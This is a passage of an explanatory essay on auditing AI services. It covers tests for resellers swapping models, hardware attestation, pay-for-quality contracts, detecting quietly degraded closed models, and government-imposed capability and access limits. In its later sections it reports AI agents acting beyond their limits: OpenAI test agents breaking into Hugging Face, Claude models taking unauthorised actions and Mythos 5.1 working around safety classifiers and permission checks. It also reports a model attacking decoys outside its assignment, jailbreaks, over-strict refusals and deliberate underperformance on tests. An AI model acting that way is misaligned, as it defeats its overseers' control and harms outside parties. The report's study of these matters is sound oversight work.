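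Miao and colleagues use even simpler questions, which ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so one might choose 7 far more often than another. The auditor asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official endpoint. For the four models they costed, an audit came to between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the stored answers to between $0.06 and $0.96.

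In trials of all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, the test detected most of the replacements very reliably. These were complete swaps between known models, so the results don't show how well the test would detect mild compression.

These audits cost far less than American food-aid reviews because the auditor can ask a trusted copy of the model the same question 1,000 times for almost nothing, instead of investigating each household. Ordinary customers may never notice a substitution, but a customer with a trusted copy can detect a crude one for pennies.

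The people most exposed to bad resellers often lack that copy because they can't reach the official endpoint, which is why they use a reseller. Someone with access could collect the reference answers for them, and testing websites have begun to offer such checks. Zhang and colleagues also found resellers displaying "model verification passed" badges, which customers cannot confirm.

### A difference is not proof of deceit

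Even a difference that chance can't explain may have an innocent cause. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one host's version of a Mistral model every time. The host's software was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the host's version about 21 per cent of the time.

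Changes in settings can also make a test reject an honest host. Hosts may add instructions, such as telling the model to act as a customer-support agent, or alter how randomly it picks words. When Fang and colleagues varied such settings on honest endpoints, model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials and their own test in none. The older test assumes that the endpoint and the reference model use the same settings, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Miao and colleagues' test can also reject an endpoint that runs the right model under different settings.

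An auditor who finds a difference should repeat the test with matched settings and ask the host for an explanation. Some changed settings do cut quality, as when a customer pays for a model that thinks and gets one that doesn't. But the customer, like the government in Hart and colleagues' prison model, may be unable to prove a breach of contract. A contract that names only the model leaves the host free to reduce its thinking.

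A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems, because hosts may treat requests that look like tests differently from ordinary ones.

### Proving which model ran

*Hardware attestation* replaces the statistical test with a signed statement from the chip. The host runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which its staff can't alter unnoticed. The processor computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one weight or line of software does, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model being sold. This check detects even an 8-bit copy that the statistical tests would miss, because the copy has a different hash.

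Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single Nvidia H100. It reduced total output by about 3 per cent with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by about 15 per cent with only one request. Large models run on many chips, so the slowdown may differ for them.

Mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly would remove the need for special hardware, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

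Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. It also requires the host to cooperate, outsiders to be able to inspect the serving software, and someone to publish the correct hashes. A reseller of a closed model doesn't run the model, so the developer would have to produce the signed statement and the reseller would have to pass it on. If the resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash really were using the right model with less thinking, attesting to the weights alone would not have revealed it. The signed statement would also have to cover the settings.

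### Paying for good answers

A customer can instead pay for the quality of the replies and leave the choice of model to the host. Hosts usually charge by the token, and the fee is the same whichever model writes the text, so a host gains by using a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) addresses this problem by proposing payments that depend on an automated score of each reply.

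To see how large the payment must be, suppose the host can save money by using a weaker model or by running the advertised one with less reasoning.

| What the host runs | Cost per task | Replies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, full thinking | 3 cents | 90% |
| Strong model, little thinking | 1.5 cents | 70% |
| Weak model | 1 cent | 60% |

With a flat fee of 4 cents a task, the host earns 1 cent by serving the model as sold, 2.5 cents by cutting the thinking and 3 cents by switching to the weak model, so it switches. Suppose instead that the customer pays only for replies that pass. Switching to the weak model saves 2 cents but loses 30 per cent of a payment, so the payment must be at least 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7 cents, to deter it. Cutting the thinking saves 1.5 cents but loses only 20 per cent of a payment, so deterring that takes at least 7.5 cents. A payment just high enough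 to prevent substitution would still leave the host a reason to cut the thinking.

At 7.5 cents per pass, the customer pays an average of 67.5 cents for ten tasks that cost the host 30 cents. The customer can pay less by grading ten tasks together and paying 44 cents only if at least eight pass. The host still profits most by using the strong model with full thinking, and the customer pays about 41 cents on average. Ten replies together are better evidence of what the host ran than one reply is, provided the host doesn't learn any results before finishing all ten. Saig and colleagues prove more generally that the best contracts correspond to the best statistical tests.

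The customer usually doesn't know the host's costs, so Saig and colleagues design *cost-robust* contracts, which work for a range of possible costs. If the customer in the example knew only that less thinking would save the host at most 2 cents, it would have to pay 10 cents per pass to be safe. In their calculations on language-model benchmarks, allowing for unknown costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive.

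All of this depends on a score that measures what the customer wants. An automated grader can check whether a program runs, but it may score long, confident legal advice above correct advice. The host then has a reason to raise its score and neglect whatever the score misses, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder puts speed before care. The two sides must also agree on who does the grading, because a customer saves money by marking good work as a failure.

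Paying for quality suits a company that wants working software and doesn't care which model wrote it, but not a researcher publishing results about GPT-5, because another model could get the same score.

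## Detecting when a developer's own model gets worse

A customer who suspects that a closed model has got worse can usually compare it only with its own past answers. The developer keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't run a trusted copy as they can when they audit a host. Past answers are a weaker reference standard because someone must have saved them before the change, and most customers become suspicious only afterwards. The comparison also requires more answers than one with a trusted copy, as with the year-on-year ration audit.

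Four things can lower the quality of answers while the product keeps its name:

- Faults: a software error damages some replies or sends requests to the wrong servers.
- Less computation: the model thinks for a shorter time before it answers.
- Changed instructions: the developer rewrites the hidden text that it adds to every prompt, for example to ask for shorter replies.
- Routing: software passes the request to another model, which may be weaker.

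OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026. According to its *Model release notes*, it shortened the Standard and Light settings on purpose, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It shortened the Extended setting by mistake. It described both changes in an entry dated 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. Users can time a reply, but a shorter time could mean that the model is faster or that it is reasoning less. In an undated forum thread, *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a user whose tasks had dropped from 30 minutes of thinking to 10 or 15 couldn't tell which had happened.

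Users notice much sooner when a developer restricts access to a model than when the model gets worse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists daily limits for voice conversations, such as three hours on the Plus plan, and names the regions where a feature is unavailable. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI said that only a limited set of organisations could use it at first. Users can easily date a restriction even when the developer doesn't explain it. In *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex reported an error message that said their accounts no longer supported GPT-5.4. The model had worked the day before, so they knew they had lost access on 10 March.

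A usage cap can also lower quality. The Decoder (2025) reported in August that ChatGPT users who reached their message limit would soon get replies from a smaller version of GPT-5 until the limit reset. OpenAI announced this switch in advance, but users who missed the announcement would still get answers and might not realise they came from a weaker model.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that damaged some replies from its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

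| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A configuration error produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai words in English replies | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

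The misrouting initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor replies while others saw nothing wrong.

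Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and their platforms misrouted far fewer requests, at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Customers therefore had something close to a trusted copy. They could have sent the same prompts to Claude through Google and through Anthropic and compared the responses, without needing any earlier measurement.

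Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and began to fix the misrouting 30 days after the misrouting started. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 9 September that Anthropic had acknowledged on its status page degraded quality in "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the 16 per cent figure on 17 September.

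Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried them on a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also wasn't continuously testing quality on the servers that handled customers' requests, though it has since promised to. A test on a correctly configured server can't detect that some customers' requests are going to other servers.

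Even tests on live servers need very large samples when few replies are bad. In the earlier example of graded replies, detecting a 10-point fall would take about 1,200 requests if it affected 16 per cent of replies, and about 490,000 if it affected 0.8 per cent.

The compiler error was hard to reproduce. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

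User reports prompted the investigation and helped engineers isolate the faults. For example, complaints about Opus 3 matched the symptoms of the compiler error, so Anthropic reversed the change on that model too. But the reports also misled the engineers, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and together the symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change it had made to its servers that day.

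Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed only the faults. Its account is fairly credible because the company admitted embarrassing mistakes and described a compiler error that the compiler's own engineers could check. But customers can't verify a denial about decisions made inside the company.

### Less thinking, lost reasoning and shorter replies

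In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results but much faster replies. It announced and explained this quality cut in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after more complaints.

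On 26 March engineers introduced a fault while trying to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead it deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions and repeated itself. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests all missed the fault. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce.

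On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep most final replies under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. Because Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, this statement fits the March change only if "models" means the weights and not the product's settings. Subscribers get the worse answers under either meaning. Less thinking also lowers Anthropic's computing costs, and outsiders can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

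None of the three changes affected customers who reached Claude directly through Anthropic's *API*, the interface for other companies' software. A Claude Code user with API access could therefore have run the same task through both and compared the results. Others relied on old records. *Mystery solved* (2026), a news report, describes how Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions. Such records can replace a baseline measured in advance, but an analyst must allow for changes in the tasks from month to month.

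### GPT-5's broken switcher

OpenAI told users about a routing failure within a day. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, an automatic switcher chose which version of the model answered each ChatGPT request. The switcher broke for part of that day. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust how the switcher chose between models and to show users more clearly which one was answering.

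The versions sold as GPT-5 differed greatly in quality. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 with high reasoning ranked first on one index of model quality, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ranked below the older GPT-4.1. A developer can therefore lower average quality by using the stronger version less often, without altering any model. For example, if the stronger version answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the weaker one 60 per cent, average accuracy falls from 75 to 72 per cent when the switcher sends 40 per cent of requests to the stronger version instead of 50.

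Users can easily detect when a request is routed to a different model if the software records which model answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex user noticed slower and different replies in February 2026. He had asked for GPT-5.3-Codex but found GPT-5.2 in the program's logs. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company reroutes some requests this way as a safety measure, and that not every version of the program notified users yet.

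### Prompts on which a model is nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that uses few tokens to detect changes in a model without a trusted copy. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly a model favours its highest-scoring next token, and at zero the model should always choose that token. Most prompts therefore get the same first token every time.

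A *border input* is a prompt on which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, for the highest score. Rounding and small variations in how the chips do arithmetic can then decide between them, so the first word varies even at temperature zero. If two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the model chooses the leading one at temperature T with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens tie exactly, the gap d between their scores is zero and each appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model moves the scores 0.05 apart. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50 to only about 51 per cent, and a tester would need more than 12,000 requests to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to more than 99 per cent, and a tester would need only a few requests to notice. On an ordinary prompt where one token's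 score is higher by 2, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature, because that token appears practically every time both before and after the change.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of them 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. In each later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three times, 15 requests in total. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to each prompt, it gives three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

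Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, which offered 78 models from 34 hosts, and found border inputs on 78 per cent of the endpoints. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints from a previous set every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public notice from the host Together AI confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer model with 14 billion.

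Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. To compare B3IT with earlier tests, the researchers made controlled changes to nine small open models and measured how well each test separated changed models from unchanged ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At GPT-4.1's prices, B3IT scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at about that cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. An earlier project that repeatedly ran ordinary benchmarks on five models stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

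The trial left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excluded many of the most capable models. The test also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It uses only the first word of the output, so it could miss a developer that lets the model start reasoning as before but stops it sooner.

B3IT would probably have had trouble detecting either Anthropic episode. When 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, a check of 15 requests had an 89 per cent chance of including no misrouted ones, assuming each request was misrouted independently. In 2026 the API didn't change, so a detector monitoring it would correctly have found no change, even though Claude Code users were getting worse answers.

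A detected change may be an improvement. Together's customers got a newer model twice the size of the one they had asked for, which may have served many of them better. A new chip or a safety update can also change which of two nearly tied outputs a model produces.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and a dispute followed over whether the model had become worse or only changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model, which was possible because OpenAI still offered both through its API. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

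However, all 500 test numbers were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version usually did the calculation, so on a test with only primes, the change in guess had looked like a collapse in ability.

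Chen and colleagues then revised their test to use equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The two results probably differ because the critics chose hard non-primes, with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than four-fifths of randomly drawn non-primes are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could probably handle many of these easy cases.

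Much of the remaining drop came from how the June version responded to the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked both versions to reason step by step. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". Without the request for reasoning, the gap was much smaller, with the March version scoring 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0 per cent.

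AI as Normal Technology distinguishes a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed exactly as written fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share rose from 52 to 70 per cent over the same period. GPT-4's capability on these problems had apparently improved, but a company whose software ran its answers directly would have found that most of them now failed.

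A tester can partly distinguish a lost capability from one that the prompt fails to bring out by rewording the prompt or removing the formatting. If the good answers return, the model still has the capability. If they don't, the capability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

### Evidence of a deliberate cut

OpenAI denied weakening GPT-4, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't accusing it of doing so on purpose. To support an accusation of deliberate weakening, a customer would have to show that the model or product changed, that its answers got worse, and that the developer intended or knowingly accepted the decline.

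Complaints are better evidence of worse answers than sceptics expected. Willison (2023) thought GPT-4's users were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. After Anthropic's second account, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". In both Anthropic episodes, users noticed problems that the company's own tests had missed. But Anthropic confirmed both cases, and nobody knows how many other waves of complaints had no real cause. Users are also poor at identifying causes, since many blamed the Claude models for faults in the program around them.

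Repeating a benchmark can show that answers got worse on particular tasks, if the tester keeps the settings the same and asks enough questions. Detecting the switcher's fall from 75 to 72 per cent would take about 3,400 questions in each period. The tester must also know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June 2023, but when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, its answers differed only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time. Confirming a decline doesn't establish the developer's motive. GPT-4's four-character answers cost much less to produce than 638-character ones, so the change could have been meant to cut costs, but it could equally have been a side effect of further training.

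Change detectors can show when a model changed, and a customer can then check whether the developer announced the change. The detectors alone don't show that the answers got worse, let alone that anyone intended them to.

A customer could test Anthropic's denial more directly by asking the same questions at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. A consistent gap in quality would be the strongest evidence an outsider could collect, but it could still come from a fault rather than a deliberate cut. Anthropic's compiler error appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes vary with how busy the servers are.

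In its update of 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened some thinking times deliberately and another by accident. Anyone could have detected both reductions by timing ChatGPT's replies before and after the update, but only OpenAI knew which was intentional.

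## Limiting what an advanced AI model does, or who may use it

Customers normally want an AI model's full capabilities. Governments sometimes want the developer to withhold some of those capabilities, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team can also find them for a gang planning to attack the hospital. The developer then answers to two principals. The government, acting for the public, needs to know that the restriction works, and customers need to know whether it takes away more than safety requires.

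The government's problem here is the reverse of the one in the public programmes. An Indonesian village official gained by handing out less rice than the rules required, but a developer usually gains by offering more, since a more useful model attracts more customers. The government therefore has to check whether the developer made the cuts it promised. Users, like the villagers, have to worry about getting less than they should. A developer that blocks every question about viruses is unlikely to cause a scandal and loses only some biologists as customers.

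A *capability limit* restricts what a model will do for its users, which is roughly a cut in service quality. A *deployment limit* restricts who may use the model, which is roughly a cut in coverage.

### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The versions have the same weights and price per token, but different safeguards.

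Fable 5 runs alongside *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps tell the user which model answered. By default, programmers who use the API get a refusal with a reason. Mythos 5 answers cybersecurity requests itself.

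The classifiers block a great deal of what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic reports no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired throughout such tests and the scores would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's.

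Anyone can check part of this by sending Fable a request and seeing whether the notice appears, but checking Mythos requires an invitation. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch, notes that outsiders had ranked Fable 5 but that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available.

Capability limits differ from quality cuts in several ways here. Most people get slightly worse service from Fable 5 on a few topics. A biologist is closer to being excluded, because at launch Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry instead. Whether she is getting lower-quality service or being refused by Fable depends on whether one counts customers or requests.

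Fable also still contains everything that Mythos does, unlike a short ration of rice, which contains less rice. Anyone who gets past the classifiers or steals the weights therefore has the full model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by theft, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority.

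Deployment limits can be just as incomplete, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic vets everyone who uses Mythos 5.1 directly, but every Claude Enterprise customer can use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

### What ordinary users lost

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and admitted that they were stricter than ideal. That figure is a poor measure of how many legitimate users they stopped. Suppose attackers account for 1,000 of a million sessions and the classifiers intervene in 40,000. Even if the classifiers catch every attacker, 39,000 of the interrupted sessions are harmless.

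The average also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. A security analyst might see the notice every morning, while a novelist may never see it. Because the notice is visible, a group of analysts could measure how often it interrupts their work. If the true rate were about 5 per cent, they could estimate it to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 1,800 sessions. They would still not know how many of those interruptions were necessary for safety, because nobody has a reference standard for that.

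Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, even though it was better at cyber attacks than Fable 5. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Free Press Journal, the new biology safeguards also raised 85 per cent fewer false alarms on harmless medical questions than Fable 5's original ones. Fable 5 had therefore blocked more than it needed to, at least in medicine, but it is unclear how much more, because an 85 per cent fall could be from 20 per cent of such questions to 3 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

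### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave users no notice. Fable would still answer people building the most advanced language models, such as those designing AI chips or the software that spreads training over many computers, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals that might take fewer precautions. Willison (2026) quoted the system card's passage on this safeguard the day after the launch.

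In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the methods for weakening the model's responses, which included rewriting the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent no more than their share of the traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening its responses to roughly a third of their requests. An auditor who sampled 1,000 requests at random from all traffic would have had a 74 per cent chance of finding no affected requests.

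Critics objected that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had announced the limit in a 319-page document but did not tell users when it affected them. Those users would have had to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake without an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Anthropic apologised within two days, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). It then switched to visibly replacing the model with Opus 4.8, as it did for other topics.

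The two principals, the government and users, have conflicting interests in whether limits are visible. A visible refusal shows a would-be attacker which request to reword, so a government might reasonably prefer hidden limits. But if developers are allowed to weaken answers secretly, users can't rely on any answer about a sensitive topic.

### A ban on foreign users

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended access for everyone. Enforcing a rule about who qualifies requires someone to check eligibility, as American states are finding with Medicaid's work requirement.

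This cut was obvious, but the reasons for it were much less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

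This is only Anthropic's side, but it shows how much depends on what counts as failure. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a particular answer, from a universal one, which unlocks most of what the safeguards block. It thinks no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. A government would therefore have to either ban every advanced model or specify how many narrow jailbreaks it will accept and how serious they can be.

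Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the Commerce Department had cleared it for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. A government that trusts the users has less need to limit the model. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

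### GPT-6 Astra's access tiers

OpenAI also kept the hacking abilities of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, from most users. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but won't create attacks. OpenAI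 released even that version in stages, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Altman apologised to frustrated users.

OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts that it considers risky. A customer whose request is refused may not know whether Astra would refuse it for everyone or only for accounts like theirs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports the company's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. The safeguards can pause or stop long tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

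The published test results for Astra come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, which most people can't use. That version scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A member of the public who repeated the tests would mostly measure how often the model refuses.

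OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but an average refusal rate can't reassure a government much, because an attacker needs only one success. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers get through, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's own refusals.

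OpenAI also gave the two models extremely hard tasks and set decoys to test whether they would instead break into surrounding systems outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran this simulation itself, and the result can't show what Astra would do if it had a different incentive to go outside its assignment.

### Why a test can't show that a limit holds

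The ration audit estimated an average, and a larger sample improved the estimate. A government that wants a model to stay below some level of ability instead needs to know the most the model can do. A single success proves that the model has an ability, but the model may fail a hundred times only because the testers prompted it badly.

The result also depends on the software around the model. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with the basic software that the tester uses for every company's model, but 95 per cent with software that its developer built to help it keep track of long tasks. If a government had capped models at 80 per cent, whether this one was legal would depend on which software the tester used.

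The lower score may be fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to a cap, and even that is normally a lower bound on what the model can do. Smaller changes can also matter. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the ExploitBench tasks a second time and told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early, its average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 steps towards a full attack.

On the same benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over another model narrowed when both could take 600 turns instead of the standard 300. A model that stays under a cap when given 300 turns might therefore exceed it when given 600.

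Models can also underperform on tests, whether or not anyone intends them to, and safeguards lower scores too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 received zero for tasks in one computer-use benchmark where its safeguards were triggered. Those zeros accurately reflect what customers get, but not the capability that someone who stole the weights would have.

### Use inside the company

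Deployment limits look much easier to verify. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a pure deployment limit, since OpenAI kept the model from the public without offering a weaker version, and anyone can confirm that it isn't on sale.

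But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the company has stopped using it. Developers normally use new models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic says its staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work, and its monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. The public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

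In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did serious harm outside the company. During a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. A government monitoring which models were on sale, and to whom, would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, paying customers had a safer version than the company used in its own tests.

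Anthropic had similar trouble. TechSpot reports that earlier Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems when tested under unusually permissive conditions. The incidents began in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

These incidents create a problem for governments, because to find out the most a model can do, someone has to run it with its safeguards off, when it is most dangerous. Anthropic responded by pausing external cyber evaluations until it had added more containment and monitoring. That was prudent, but outsiders had less evidence during the pause.

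### Who checks the developers

Anthropic ran most of the tests of both Claude generations itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It also said that it wasn't verifying whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

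Government testers sometimes get deeper access. In an earlier collaboration, Anthropic let the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack several versions of its classifiers before and after release. They found weaknesses, which Anthropic then fixed. Hours of testing are a poor measure of its quality. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short test before the launch, while a public contest with more than 1,000 hours of attempts had produced none.

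The public may not hear what these testers find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes CAISI's researchers as calling the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the quotation comes from Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which would leave users to learn CAISI's findings from the company it examined.

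Anthropic has since proposed giving governments earlier access to new models, with its own engineers helping the evaluators, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The engineers know best how to get the most out of a model, but they work for the agent, so evaluators should be free to try methods the engineers didn't suggest.

Three newer checks could go further.

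| Check | Status in early October 2026 | Could it cover internal use? | Can a developer refuse? |
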